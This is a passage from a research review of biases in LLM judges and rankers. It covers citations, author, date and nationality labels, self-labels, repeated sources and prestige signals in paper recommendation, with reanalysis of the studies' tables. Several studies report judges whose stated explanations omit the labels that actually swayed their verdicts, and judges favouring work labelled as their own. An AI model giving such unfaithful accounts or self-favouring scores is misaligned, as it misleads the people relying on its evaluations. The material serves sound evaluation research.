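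Each judge was prompted to pick the better answer overall, or to call a tie if the two were equally good. The judges saw each HotpotQA pair in both orders and under three wordings of the prompt, which gave 1,200 verdicts per judge on the edited pairs and 6,000 on the natural ones. The table shows how often the cited answer won.

| Judge | HotpotQA, edited | FinQA, edited | HotpotQA, natural |
|---|---|---|---|
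| GPT-5.5 | 85.8% | 83.5% | 93.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.9% | 42.3% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 47.2% | 44.2% | 24.6% |

Almost all of the other verdicts on the HotpotQA pairs were ties. The plain answer won at most 0.3 percent of comparisons on the edited pairs and at most 1 percent on the natural ones. All three judges therefore tended to favor citations and differed mainly in how often they returned a tie.

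Human annotators checked some of the natural pairs but none of the edited ones. The reason to treat the edited pairs as equivalent is how Zhao and colleagues built them. In their printed example, about Ed Wood, the citation adds no new facts. For the natural pairs, the annotators' doubtful cases could account for 8.5 points of the effect. Subtracting those points would leave a signed effect of about +85 points for GPT-5.5, +14 for Claude and +15 for DeepSeek. The preference would remain, but over a third of the measured effect for Claude and DeepSeek could reflect real differences between the answers.

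GPT-5.5's preference was stronger on natural pairs than on edited ones, while the other two judges' preferences were only about half as strong on natural pairs as on edited ones. Natural answers may display their sources less prominently, and GPT-5.5 may respond to subtler displays than the other judges do, but this is a guess because Zhao and colleagues did not measure prominence.

Claude's and DeepSeek's rates near 50 percent on the edited pairs may also be averages of quite different results in the two answer orders. Their preference for citations varied most with the order, whereas GPT-5.5's win rate for cited answers differed by only 2.7 points between the two.

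### Which part of the citation matters

Zhao and colleagues compared each plain HotpotQA answer with six variants to find out what the judges were responding to. Each judge gave 400 verdicts per variant. The table shows the effects in percentage points, where a positive number means the judge preferred the variant.

| Added to the plain answer | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
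| Full citation | +74.2 | +51.5 | +46.8 |
| Source names only | +58.8 | +28.2 | +9.5 |
| Empty citation shell | −48.0 | −2.0 | +11.8 |
| Evidence text with no source | −83.8 | −1.2 | −16.5 |
| Sentence identifiers only | −4.5 | 0.0 | +0.8 |
| Filler | −99.5 | −99.8 | −92.2 |

GPT-5.5 responded strongly to source names. Answers with added names won 58.8 percent of their comparisons with the plain version and never lost. Answers with added evidence text but no source never won, and lost 83.8 percent. In the printed example, the plain answer already gives the evidence, so adding it again without a source would read as repetition. Answers with both the names and the evidence, in a full citation, won about three comparisons in four.

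None of the three judges rewarded the added evidence text, which controls for length better than filler does. A preference for longer or more detailed answers therefore can't explain why they rewarded full citations.

Claude called a tie in at least 98 percent of comparisons involving the empty shell or the evidence text, so an empty citation or repeated evidence apparently neither helped nor hurt an answer. Claude did not treat every addition as neutral, since it rejected filler almost every time. Source names alone helped the answer, but the full citation helped almost twice as much.

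For all three models, a full citation had a more positive effect than the separate effects of source names and evidence text added together. For DeepSeek, source names alone added 9.5 points and evidence text alone subtracted 16.5, a total of −7, but the full citation added 46.8. For Claude, the separate effects add up to +27 and the full citation scored +51.5. For GPT-5.5, the figures were −25 and +74.2. The full citation also had formatting that the other two variants lacked, so the extra gain may not come entirely from pairing a name with its evidence.

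Because of these differences, the same citation fault could have different consequences under different judges. Suppose a search assistant fails to load its sources and shows an empty citation block. Judging by this table, GPT-5.5 would often mark the answer down, Claude would usually ignore the block, and DeepSeek would sometimes prefer the answer because of it.

GPT-5.5's effect for the full citation is lower here than the +85.8 in the main test, although both tests used HotpotQA pairs. The main test pooled three wordings of the prompt, while the 400 verdicts here would cover only one wording in both orders. If this explains the gap, a change of wording moved GPT-5.5's result by more than 10 points. The other two judges' results hardly differed between the tests.

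None of the variants named a wrong or irrelevant source. The experiment shows that naming sources can make judges prefer an answer, but not whether the judges checked that the sources suited the question.

### When one answer is better

A citation mattered less when the plain answer was better. Besides the equivalent pairs, Zhao and colleagues used 100 pairs in which the plain answer was slightly more specific, and the 100 pairs in which the cited answer had a missing or weakened step. In both sets, the two responses in each pair reached the same correct final answer. The table shows how often each judge preferred the cited answer under an ordinary prompt.

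| Plain answer compared with the cited one | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 85.8% | 50.9% | 47.2% |
| Slightly more specific | 50.5% | 10.0% | 24.5% |
| More complete | 0% | 0% | 0% |

People could barely tell which answers were slightly more specific. Both annotators preferred the plain answer in only 1 of those 100 pairs, and at least one called a tie in 96. Yet this small difference was associated with a much lower win rate for the cited answers. Cited answers that were missing a step won no comparisons.

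On this evidence, newer judges use citations mainly to choose between answers of similar quality. That still matters for benchmarks, because developers often want to compare systems that perform similarly. However, the three sets contain different pairs, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their templates may have left surface patterns that make the weaker answer easy to spot. Judges might do less well with naturally occurring omissions.

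In another set of 150 pairs, one answer had a wrong conclusion, and the citation was on either that answer or the correct one. Zhao and colleagues report that the judges chose correctly in at least 93 percent of these comparisons. But the detailed results for this set come from a protocol that removes citations before the final comparison, so they can't show how well a judge resists a citation it can see.

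### How a preference becomes a ranking

A benchmark combines many such verdicts into a ranking, so Zhao and colleagues also tested whether citations could raise a system's rank. They compared four systems on 200 HotpotQA questions: one gave a bare answer, one a full answer without citations, one an equivalent full answer with citations, and one a partial answer with citations. They paired each system with every other on every question, in both answer orders, making 1,200 comparisons per system. A win earned one point and a tie half a point, and a system's score is the percentage of available points it earned.

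The two full answers should both score 83.3, because each should always beat the partial and bare answers and always tie with the other. If the partial answer always beats the bare one, it scores 33.3 and the bare answer scores 0. The first row of the table shows these calculated scores, and the other rows show the actual results under an ordinary prompt.

| Judge | Bare answer | Full, plain | Full, cited | Partial, cited |
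|---|---|---|---|---|
| No citation effect (calculated) | 0 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.4 | 66.6 | 98.2 | 15.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.5 | 76.8 | 89.3 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 1.7 | 80.1 | 82.5 | 35.7 |

GPT-5.5 preferred the full answer with citations to the full answer without them in 371 of 400 direct comparisons, and never preferred the one without. The two should have tied, but the cited version led by almost 32 points. Had it won all 400 comparisons, the scores would have been 100 and 66.7, a lead of 33.3 points. Claude preferred the cited version in 147 of 400 comparisons and called the rest ties, which gave the cited version a lead of 12.5 points.

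GPT-5.5 did not reward every citation, however. Its score implies that the cited answer with incomplete evidence earned at most 47.5 percent of the available points against the short answer with no evidence.

DeepSeek chose the cited version in only 4 of the 400 direct comparisons between full answers, but in 47 percent of comparisons on the edited pairs. Both tests used HotpotQA questions and answers with equivalent content. Perhaps the two tests displayed citations differently, in which case DeepSeek's choices depend heavily on format. An audit of one citation style would then be weak evidence of how the same judge responds to another.

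### What could reconcile the studies

The three main studies differ in many ways. The table lists the differences most likely to matter and shows whether anyone has tested each one while keeping the rest of the set-up the same.

| Difference | Ye and colleagues | Feuer and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Tested separately? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Six models from 2024 or earlier | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Flash | Between judges, yes; between generations, only in part |
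| Relevance of the source | Invented to suit the question | Suited to the field, or to GPT-4's answer | Matches the answer's own evidence | No |
| Placement | End | End, or throughout the text | Block at the end in the printed example | Partly |
| What the prompt asks for | Depth and detail, among other things | Conciseness, among other things | Better answer overall | No |
| Number of references | One | A list, or five to seven | Sources for the evidence used | No |
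| Ties allowed | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The choice of judge matters. When Zhao and colleagues gave the same pairs to three judges, the win rate for cited answers ranged from 47 to 86 percent. It is unclear whether newer judges are less susceptible. Among the OpenAI models in CALM, GPT-4-Turbo was much less affected than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the newer GPT-4o was more affected than GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-5.5, which is newer still, showed the strongest preference in TraceJudgeBench. These results don't suggest steady progress, though the studies used different edits. Running GPT-5.5 on the answers from Feuer and colleagues' experiment, or GPT-4o-mini on Zhao and colleagues' pairs, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the judges.

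Relevance is probably the most promising of the untested explanations. TraceJudgeBench's citations match evidence in the answer, while Feuer and colleagues added references chosen for a broad field or for another model's answer. Their more targeted references reduced the loss by only one point, but this does not rule out relevance, because those references suited GPT-4's answer and could have been a poor fit for the answers they were added to. A fair test would put relevant and irrelevant references in the same places in the same answers.

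A judge without search tools has little means of telling whether a source is real, so that may matter less than whether the source is relevant. Khurana and colleagues provide indirect evidence for this. They found that both real and fabricated citations increased the rate of wrong responses across seven models, while the venue's prestige made almost no difference. Fabricated citations on true claims had the largest effect, raising the rate by 3 to 22 points.

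Where citations appear is unlikely to explain much. Feuer and colleagues found nearly the same loss whether references were at the end or throughout the text, though the two methods also used different references. GPT-5.5 preferred cited answers even when the citations were in a block at the end.

The judge's instructions could matter more. CALM's prompt includes depth and level of detail as criteria, which a citation might seem to add, whereas Arena-Hard-Auto's prompt includes conciseness. Feuer and colleagues found that changing the judge's instructions affected benchmark results more than most other choices in the set-up. They didn't vary the instructions in their experiment with references, so the effect of instructions on how judges score citations remains untested.

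The kind of question may also affect how judges respond to citations. Many of Arena-Hard-Auto's questions are requests for technical help, such as how to build a chatbot, and a user who wants working code may not need academic references. HotpotQA and FinQA questions require facts and calculations that a reader might want to check. Results for the two were similar in TraceJudgeBench, but neither resembles a request for code.

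An answer can also have too many references. Feuer and colleagues' second method added at least five references to each answer, while CALM added one. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* reports that a judge called Skywork tended to favor answers with fewer citations, but this is only a correlation.

Feuer et al. and Zhao et al. both used pairwise comparisons and allowed ties, so the verdict format can't explain the main disagreement. None of the three studies had a judge score cited and plain answers one at a time. A citation might be less noticeable without a plain version beside it, or it might affect the score more because the judge has less other information to use.

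Ties make it harder to compare either study with CALM. Claude called a tie in 77 percent of comparisons on TraceJudgeBench's natural pairs, so forcing it to choose could have put the signed effect anywhere from −54 to almost +100 points.

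## Labels that name an author or a source

In a label test, the experimenter leaves the answer unchanged and varies only a statement about its origin, such as "Response 1 was written by a human expert in the field." This avoids most of the confounders in citation tests, where the answer itself changes.

Label tests are hard to interpret because there may be no neutral label. A judge that prefers an answer "by an expert" to one "by an unknown source" may be rewarding the expert or marking down the unknown source. Only a run without labels can separate the two effects. A label can also clash with the text. If an answer that mentions smartphones is dated 1950, a judge might react to the mismatch rather than to the date itself.

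### Experts, people and language models

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3 70B. Newer models have since replaced all six. The paper extended *The Silent Judge*, a workshop paper by three of the same researchers that tested two judges. Each judge compared 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a dataset from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. The judge had to pick a winner and give a short reason. It then received the same pair in the same order with the labels swapped.

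The paper defines the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip when the labels are swapped, but it reports the signed change in how often the judge picks the first answer. On ELI5, GPT-4o picked the first answer in 62 percent of pairs when that answer had the expert label and the second had the unknown label, and in 44 percent when the labels were swapped, which gives the reported shift of 18 points. Over both runs, the answer with the expert label won 118 of 200 verdicts.

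When "human" replaced "expert" in the label, GPT-4o picked the first answer in 54 and 47 percent of pairs, a shift of 7 points. With only 100 pairs, this is weak evidence. Chance could easily explain the difference if, for example, 14 verdicts followed the human label and 7 went against it. The 18-point shift is stronger evidence, since even a split of 29 to 11 would be unlikely to arise by chance.

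Marioriyad and colleagues rank the labels in the order expert, human, LLM, unknown, but the evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others. The evidence for putting "expert" first comes only from GPT-4o on ELI5. No judge saw "expert" directly against "human", so that step is inferred by comparing the 18 points with the 7. The preference for "human" over "LLM" is much better supported, since all six judges showed it on LitBench, by 7 to 45 points. For "LLM" over "unknown", the paper reports shifts of only 2 to 4 points for two judges, which are too small to distinguish from zero with 100 pairs.

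The preference for human authors is probably not mainly due to the labels' wording, though wording might explain some of it because "written" sounds better than "generated". In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people and AI models picked the passage closer to a given literary style. Without labels, people chose the AI passage 55.3 percent of the time. With labels, both the people and the models leaned toward whichever passage was labeled as human. The bias was about as large when the labels instead read "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", or "an award-winning AI" and "a human".

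### Dates, schooling and the author's background

Labels about when a text was written changed verdicts more than most labels about who wrote it. On ELI5, GPT-4o picked the first answer in 72 percent of pairs when that answer was dated 2025 and the other 1950, and in 42 percent when the dates were swapped, a shift of 30 percentage points. The table gives the results for stories, where a date should matter less. The number in brackets is the percentage of the judge's explanations that mention the label.

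| Judge, on LitBench | "Human" over "LLM" | "2025" over "1950" | "Educated" over "uneducated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 (0) | 16 (0) | 8 (1.5) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 (0) | 9 (1) | 19 (3) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 (1.5) | 31 (0) | 35 (6.5) |
| Qwen3 235B | 25 (0) | 29 (5) | 74 (13) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 (0) | 71 (0) | 65 (1.5) |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 (0) | 14 (0) | 46 (5.5) |

A shift of 74 points means the story with the "educated" label won 87 percent of Qwen3's verdicts. Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts tracked the date label almost as closely, so the labels largely determined which stories it chose.

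Other labels had smaller effects. Judges tended to favor older authors, but they favored newer texts. Gender labels shifted verdicts by at most 6 points and ethnicity labels by at most 8, with no consistent direction for either. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the judges were effectively neutral on both, but with 100 pairs per test, they could have missed a steady bias of a few points.

### What the explanations leave out

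GPT-4o never mentioned the expert label in its explanations. An 18-point shift means that in at least 18 of the 100 pairs, the verdict followed the expert label both times. One of the two verdicts in each of those pairs must therefore differ from the verdict the judge would have given without labels. If a judge mentioned the label whenever it changed the verdict, the label would appear in at least 18 of the 200 explanations, or 9 percent. For the 7-point shift the minimum is 3.5 percent, so the lack of mentions there is weaker evidence that the explanations omit the label's influence.

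A judge's explanations are a poor guide to whether labels influence its verdicts. Marioriyad and colleagues call the share of explanations that mention a label the cue acknowledgment rate, and treat a high rate as a sign of transparency. In their results, however, most of the large effects came with hardly any mentions, and frequent mentions did not always come with a large effect. On ELI5, Qwen3 mentioned the authors' ethnicity in 46 percent of its explanations, but the label shifted its verdicts by only 3 points. Gemma mentioned it in 25 percent, and its verdicts did not shift. With date labels, both judges mentioned the date in about half of their explanations, and their verdicts shifted by more than 30 points.

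Explicit mentions were also much rarer for stories than for factual answers, averaging 2 percent on LitBench and 10 percent on ELI5, although the average shift was larger for stories (23 points against 18). This is possibly because a date is easier to cite as a reason to doubt a scientific explanation than as a reason to criticize a story.

### One statement, ten attributions

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested source labels on political and social statements. *Science Advances* published it in November 2025 as *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*; the detailed figures here are from the preprint. OpenAI's o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral each wrote 50 statements on each of 24 topics, for a total of 4,800. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten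 conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. In one condition, the statement had no source. In the others, the prompt attributed it to "a person", to a person from France, China or the United States, to an unnamed LLM, or to one of the four models by name.

Without a source, average ratings were above 90 percent for every pairing of a writer and a rater. These ratings measure how much the models agreed with the statements, not how often two raters gave the same verdict. Because the ratings were already close to the maximum, a label could lower them much more than it could raise them, which may partly explain why most of the effects were negative.

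The largest falls came when the author was "a person from China". All four models agreed less, including Deepseek Reasoner, which a Chinese company developed and which had the largest fall, 6.2 points over all topics. On international politics the falls were larger:

| Rater | Change for "a person from China", international politics |
|---|---|
| Deepseek Reasoner | −24.4 |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 |
| Mistral | −4.5 (not statistically significant) |
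| o3-mini | −2.6 |

These averages combine three topics with very different results. Deepseek Reasoner's rating fell by 23.2 points for statements about the war in Ukraine and rose by 1.2 for statements about the war in Gaza. Each topic had the same number of statements, so the rating for statements about Taiwan's sovereignty must have fallen by about 51 points. That is roughly two thirds of the average rating of about 79 that the model gave those statements without a source. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a news release about the study, puts the fall on topics such as Taiwan at "up to 75 percent", which could be a relative fall for one group of statements.

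Germani and Spitale attribute this to the models judging a statement by the views they expect its author to hold, rather than to hostility toward Chinese people. Deepseek Reasoner scored a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85 percent when it came from "a person" and 0 when it came from "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. Grok 2 scored a statement in favor of universal public healthcare at 95 percent from "a person" and 0 from "a person from the USA", because the proposal didn't match the American system. The judges' explanations openly cited the label as the reason, unlike in most of Marioriyad and colleagues' tests.

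If this account is right, the models were judging whether such a person would make the statement instead of whether it was sound. The account fits the finding that ratings didn't visibly fall for statements about the environment, where an author's nationality suggests no particular view. But the examples come from cases that already showed large falls, so they are only a weak test of the account. A proper test would attribute statements that match the Chinese government's position to "a person from China", and ratings for those statements shouldn't fall.

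Labels that named an LLM changed agreement much less. Compared with no source, they lowered it by 0.85 points for Mistral, 0.53 for Deepseek Reasoner and 0.34 for Grok 2. The label "a person" also slightly lowered agreement for these three models, so some of this small effect may come from having any label at all. For o3-mini, both "a person" and "an LLM" raised agreement by about 0.6 points.

### Labels on newer judges

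The judges in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, give higher scores to work they believe is their own. A judge may recognise its own writing style, so the models chose items from a fixed list instead of writing prose. Each model picked the 20 story ingredients it considered most useful from 200 one-sentence descriptions, and the judges scored these selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

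For each of ten judges, Chae and colleagues matched 40 of the judge's own selections with 40 by other models that it had scored almost equally without labels. They then showed the judge every selection twice, once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". The average score was about 4.9 with the first label and 4.5 with the second, whichever model had made the selection. All ten judges gave higher scores with the "own" label. Compared with the unlabeled scores, "your own" raised scores and "another language model" lowered them. An "expert against unknown" test lacks this unlabeled baseline.

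Germani and Spitale found nearly the reverse. Three of their four models agreed less with statements when told the statements were their own. Their models rated agreement with political claims, whereas those in the other study scored creative choices, and the two sets of models are a generation apart. Neither result supports a general rule that judges favor work labeled as their own.

The most recent test suggests there may be no general rule for other labels either. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to score the writing in four of his own documents from 0 to 10. He varied only the file name, which was either "Document" or "Document from" followed by Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each judge scored each document 152 times under each file name.

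On average, GPT-6.1 Sol scored the documents 0.09 points lower when the file name included a model's name than when it included "Sergey" or no name. Gemini 4 Argon scored them 0.20 lower, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored them 0.12 higher. Claude and Gemini scored "Chen" about 0.05 below "Sergey", while GPT scored the two names the same. These average effects are small, but some effects on individual documents were larger. Gemini scored "Chen" 0.24 points above "Sergey" on an exam answer and 0.35 below on a book extract. Claude scored the exam answer 0.75 points higher under its own name than under a rival's, and the book extract 0.56 lower.

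Popov's margins of error for the averages are very narrow because each average rests on thousands of scores. They describe these four documents well but are a poor guide to others. If we treat the four documents as the sample, Claude's average penalty of 0.05 for "Chen" has a standard error of about 0.12, so it can't be distinguished from zero. The repeated scores do establish that the label effect differs from document to document.

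The way the judge receives the label may matter too. In Popov's main experiment, the file name appeared in the prompt, and the name "Claude" raised the exam answer's average score from 3.56 to 4.25. In a different set-up, where Claude opened an uploaded file, the same name lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49.

### Government, newspapers and repetition

Judges and search assistants often have to choose between sources that contradict each other. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied how 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families make that choice. The models read two tables that described the same invented person, building or event but differed in one detail. For example, one table might give Sarah Kim's date of birth as October 15, 1986, and the other as August 14, 1987. The models then had to choose between the two dates when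 asked for her date of birth.

Because everything was fictional, the models couldn't fall back on what they had learned in training. Schuster and colleagues measured the probability that a model gave to option A, first with no sources (*C*) and then with a source above each table (*C*′):

source preference = *P*(A | *C*′) − *P*(A | *C*)

If a model gave the 1986 date a probability of 50 percent without sources, and 70 percent when that date was attributed to a civil registry and the other date to a social media user, its preference for the registry would be +20 points. The reported figures are averages over 7,440 such conflicts, each presented in both orders.

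Every model preferred a table with a source to one marked "No source available". Overall, the models preferred government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users, and 11 of the 13 ranked both government and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. Models also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. To check that they weren't just responding to a large number, Schuster and colleagues relabeled the circulation figure as an article ID, and the preference disappeared. An author's academic title, age or gender made little difference.

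When asked directly which of two sources was more credible, the models mostly picked the kind they followed in the experiment. But in 38 of 195 comparisons, their choices in the experiment significantly favored the source they had not picked.

Repetition could overturn the models' whole ranking of sources. When a social media user's table appeared twice against one government table, the models switched to the user's version, with an average change of 30.0 points. Two different users with a copy each produced a change of 33.9 points. But when both users were named above a single table, the change was only 6.2 points, and the models still preferred the government's. The models responded to seeing the same text again, while a second person vouching for it added little. This is a flaw, since copied claims gain unearned weight and real corroboration gets very little. Telling the models to assess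 the sources and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

Schuster and colleagues therefore retrained Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models. They kept a frozen copy as a "teacher" and trained a "student" to give the same probabilities as the teacher, whether or not a table was repeated. With *C*ᵤ for a prompt without repetition and *C*ᵣ for the same prompt with one table repeated, the student minimises:

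loss = 0.2 · *D*(teacher(*C*ᵤ) ‖ student(*C*ᵤ)) + 0.8 · *D*(teacher(*C*ᵤ) ‖ student(*C*ᵣ))

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they become more different. The term weighted 0.2 preserves the model's existing preferences between sources. The term weighted 0.8 penalises the student for changing its answer when a table appears twice. A short final round of training used only the term that preserves preferences. The training data had newspapers and named people as sources, and the test used two new types, government agencies and social media users.

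Together with a prompt to consider credibility, the training greatly reduced the effect of repetition:

| Gemma 3 4B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of repetition, government against no source | 45.9 | 9.55 |
| Preference for government over no source | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Effect of repetition, government against social media | 33.2 | 7.2 |
| Preference for government over social media | 3.4 | 9.1 |

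The training reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2 percent when the rival table had no source and by 78.3 percent when it came from social media. It also weakened the model's preference for a government source over no source by about a quarter, and nearly tripled its slight preference for a government source over social media. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicate tables would have worked just as well in this experiment. The training would be more useful where copies are hard to spot, such as when websites reword the same claim, but they haven't tested it there.

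### When a source label is evidence

A judge should take some labels into account. If a regulator's website and a blog differ on what the regulator's rule says, the regulator's version deserves more weight because the regulator wrote the rule. The same label should count for less when the question is whether the rule has worked, because the regulator has a stake in the answer. Schuster and colleagues make a similar point with an early study of credibility, in which Americans trusted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer over the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines. An individual can be a better source than an institution, and no ranking of sources holds for every subject.

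In their own test, the preference for government could partly be a preference for the most relevant source. They matched the agencies to the subject, so the source for a person's date of birth was a civil registry, where one would look it up, while the newspapers had generic names such as "Herald".

A person's nationality has no such connection with the strength of their argument about Taiwan or healthcare. It could matter if they were describing their own experience of a country's hospitals, but Germani and Spitale's statements argued for positions. Similarly, a date of 1950 doesn't make a story worse, though it is a reason for caution about a medical answer.

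The expert label is harder to place. In terms of probability, a label should change the judge's mind by this much:

odds after the label = odds before × *P*(label | answer is better) ÷ *P*(label | answer is worse)

Both probabilities are conditional on the text. A label adds almost no information when the judge can check every step of a proof. But if an answer gives a drug dose that the judge can't verify, the judge could reasonably use an expert label to choose between two answers that look equally good. The same holds for a paper's venue or author in a selection task.

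In the label experiments the ratio is exactly 1, because the experimenters assigned the labels without regard to quality, but the judges could not detect this. The shifts in their verdicts prove that they use labels and show that the verdicts were wrong for those pairs. If labels were usually true, though, a judge that gave some weight to "expert" on factual questions might do better than one that gave it none. Whether labels are usually true depends largely on who attaches them. A journal that has confirmed an author's credentials can supply a useful label, but if the writer of an answer can add "written by an expert" to the prompt, weak answers will carry the label as often as strong ones.

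## Rankers: choosing among documents and papers

An LLM judge can often call a tie between two answers, but an LLM ranker may face ten or a hundred documents and has to put one first, even if several would serve equally well. If ten papers answer a query equally well and the ranker slightly prefers famous venues, the paper from the most famous venue may come first every time, and a reader who asked for a single recommendation would never see the other nine.

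A judge assesses the quality of an answer, while a ranker should assess relevance, meaning how well a document meets the query. An author's fame may be evidence that a paper is sound, but it is hardly evidence that the paper addresses the query. When relevance is the only criterion, there is therefore a stronger case for calling a ranker's preference for prestige a bias than there is for a judge's.

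### Papers with swapped and inflated prestige

In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) tested whether prestige changes which paper a model recommends. They collected 1,250 computer science papers, 50 on each of 25 topics, and wrote ten queries per topic. For each of the 250 queries, they gave a model ten papers: three from the top tier, three from the middle, two from the bottom and two recent "emerging" ones. Each entry listed the paper's title, abstract, year, venue and citation count, and its authors' affiliations and h-indices. (An author with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.) The model recommended one paper and briefly justified its choice.

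The models answered each query under three conditions, with the same titles, abstracts and order of papers:

- In the original condition, every paper had its real details.
- In the swapped condition, high-tier and low-tier papers exchanged their prestige details. One paper on sentiment analysis, from a leading conference and with 767 citations, traded places with a paper from a minor venue with 60.
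- In the inflated condition, middle-tier papers gained elite venues and affiliations, h-indices of 50 to 80, and three to five times their real citations. One paper went from 22 citations to 110, and its best-known author's h-index from 4 to 77.

Eight models gave 17,898 usable responses. Compared with the original condition, 39.2 percent of recommendations changed after the swap and 21.7 percent after the inflation. These figures combine results from a neutral prompt and two prompts with instructions to ignore prestige. With the neutral prompt alone, 44.2 percent of recommendations changed after the swap.

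| Model | Changed after swap | Changed after inflation | Inflated papers chosen, relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.4% | 12.4% | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.8% | 11.6% | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9% | 15.5% | 0.97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.2% | 14.0% | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 41.9% | 35.4% | 1.14 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 22.0% | 1.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.6% | 28.8% | 1.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2% | 35.2% | 1.10 |

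The three large commercial models changed their picks least after the swap. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller commercial model that Jinadu and colleagues tested separately, had a swapped rate of 37.6 percent, within the range of the small open models. The gap therefore probably depends more on a model's size or training than on whether its weights are public, though the study included no large open models.

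The query's topic mattered almost as much as the model. After the swap, 15.7 percent of recommendations changed for queries about attention mechanisms and 57.8 percent for queries about text summarization. This may be because some queries had one clearly suitable paper among the ten and others had several, but nobody rated the papers' relevance.

### Which prestige signals carry weight

To find out which details mattered most, Jinadu and colleagues ran a pilot with Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. Ten entries shared one title and abstract and differed only in their prestige details. A regression on 15,000 observations then related those details to the models' choices. The resulting weights define a paper's composite authority score, in which each signal runs from 0 to 1 within its topic:

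authority = 0.353 · venue + 0.292 · median h-index + 0.187 · highest h-index + 0.137 · citations + 0.031 · affiliation

Venue had the most weight and affiliation had almost none, with a slightly negative coefficient in the regression. The order was the same for all three models, but they are all small, and GPT-5.4 or Claude might weigh the signals differently.

The five signals together also predicted the choices poorly. The regression's McFadden *R*² was 0.033, where 0 means the predictors add nothing. Because the titles and abstracts were identical, the models had little besides these signals and the order of the entries to base a choice on, so order and chance presumably decided many of the choices.

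The models' justifications suggested a different order. About 18 percent of the justifications in the main experiment mentioned authority. Citation counts made up 38.3 percent of those mentions, and venues less than 3 percent. As in the label tests by Marioriyad and colleagues, the justifications were a poor guide to what had influenced the choice.

### How much of the change is chance

Jinadu and colleagues treat any changed recommendation as evidence of bias "by construction", which would hold if a model always gave the same answer to the same prompt. But they ran each prompt once, at the providers' default settings, which usually involve some random sampling, and they report no reruns of unchanged prompts in the paper or its appendices. In CALM, the judges changed between 7 and 15 percent of their verdicts when the input stayed the same, even though they were choosing between only two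 answers. The rates of about 12 percent for GPT-5.4 and Claude after inflation could therefore be entirely random variation.

Comparing the tiers of the recommended papers gets around this problem. Random changes should roughly cancel out, because a model is as likely to switch from a top-tier paper to a low-tier one as the reverse. A shift in the tiers' overall shares of recommendations is therefore evidence that prestige affects the model's choices.

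| Papers' real tier | Top | Middle | Low | Emerging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of candidates | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Share of picks, original | 52.1% | 20.8% | 11.8% | 15.3% |
| Share of picks, swapped | 32.5% | 29.0% | 20.2% | 18.3% |
| Share of picks, inflated | 49.1% | 22.8% | 12.0% | 16.1% |

After the swap, the top tier's share fell by 19.6 points, so prestige must have changed at least about 20 percent of recommendations, half of the reported 39.2 percent. The other half could be due to prestige, chance or both. After the inflation, the top tier's share fell by only 3 points, so by the same reasoning we can attribute only 3 of the 21.7 points to prestige. Firmly telling the models to ignore prestige lowered the rate of changed recommendations after the inflation only from 21.8 to 21.0 percent, which is what we would expect if most of those changes were random.

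A separate measure also shows a weak effect of inflation. The models chose inflated papers in 27.1 percent of responses, against 25.6 percent expected by chance, a ratio of 1.06. Jinadu and colleagues report that this difference is significant at *p* < 0.001. With about 6,000 responses, a simple test gives a *p*-value nearer 0.01, and even that test assumes the 24 responses to each query are independent.

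The 25.6 percent chance rate implies that about two and a half of the ten papers were inflated on average, but the paper's discussion refers to a single inflated paper, for which the chance rate would be 10 percent. Also, if the inflated papers all came from the middle tier, they can't have won 27.1 percent of all picks, because that whole tier won only 22.8 percent.

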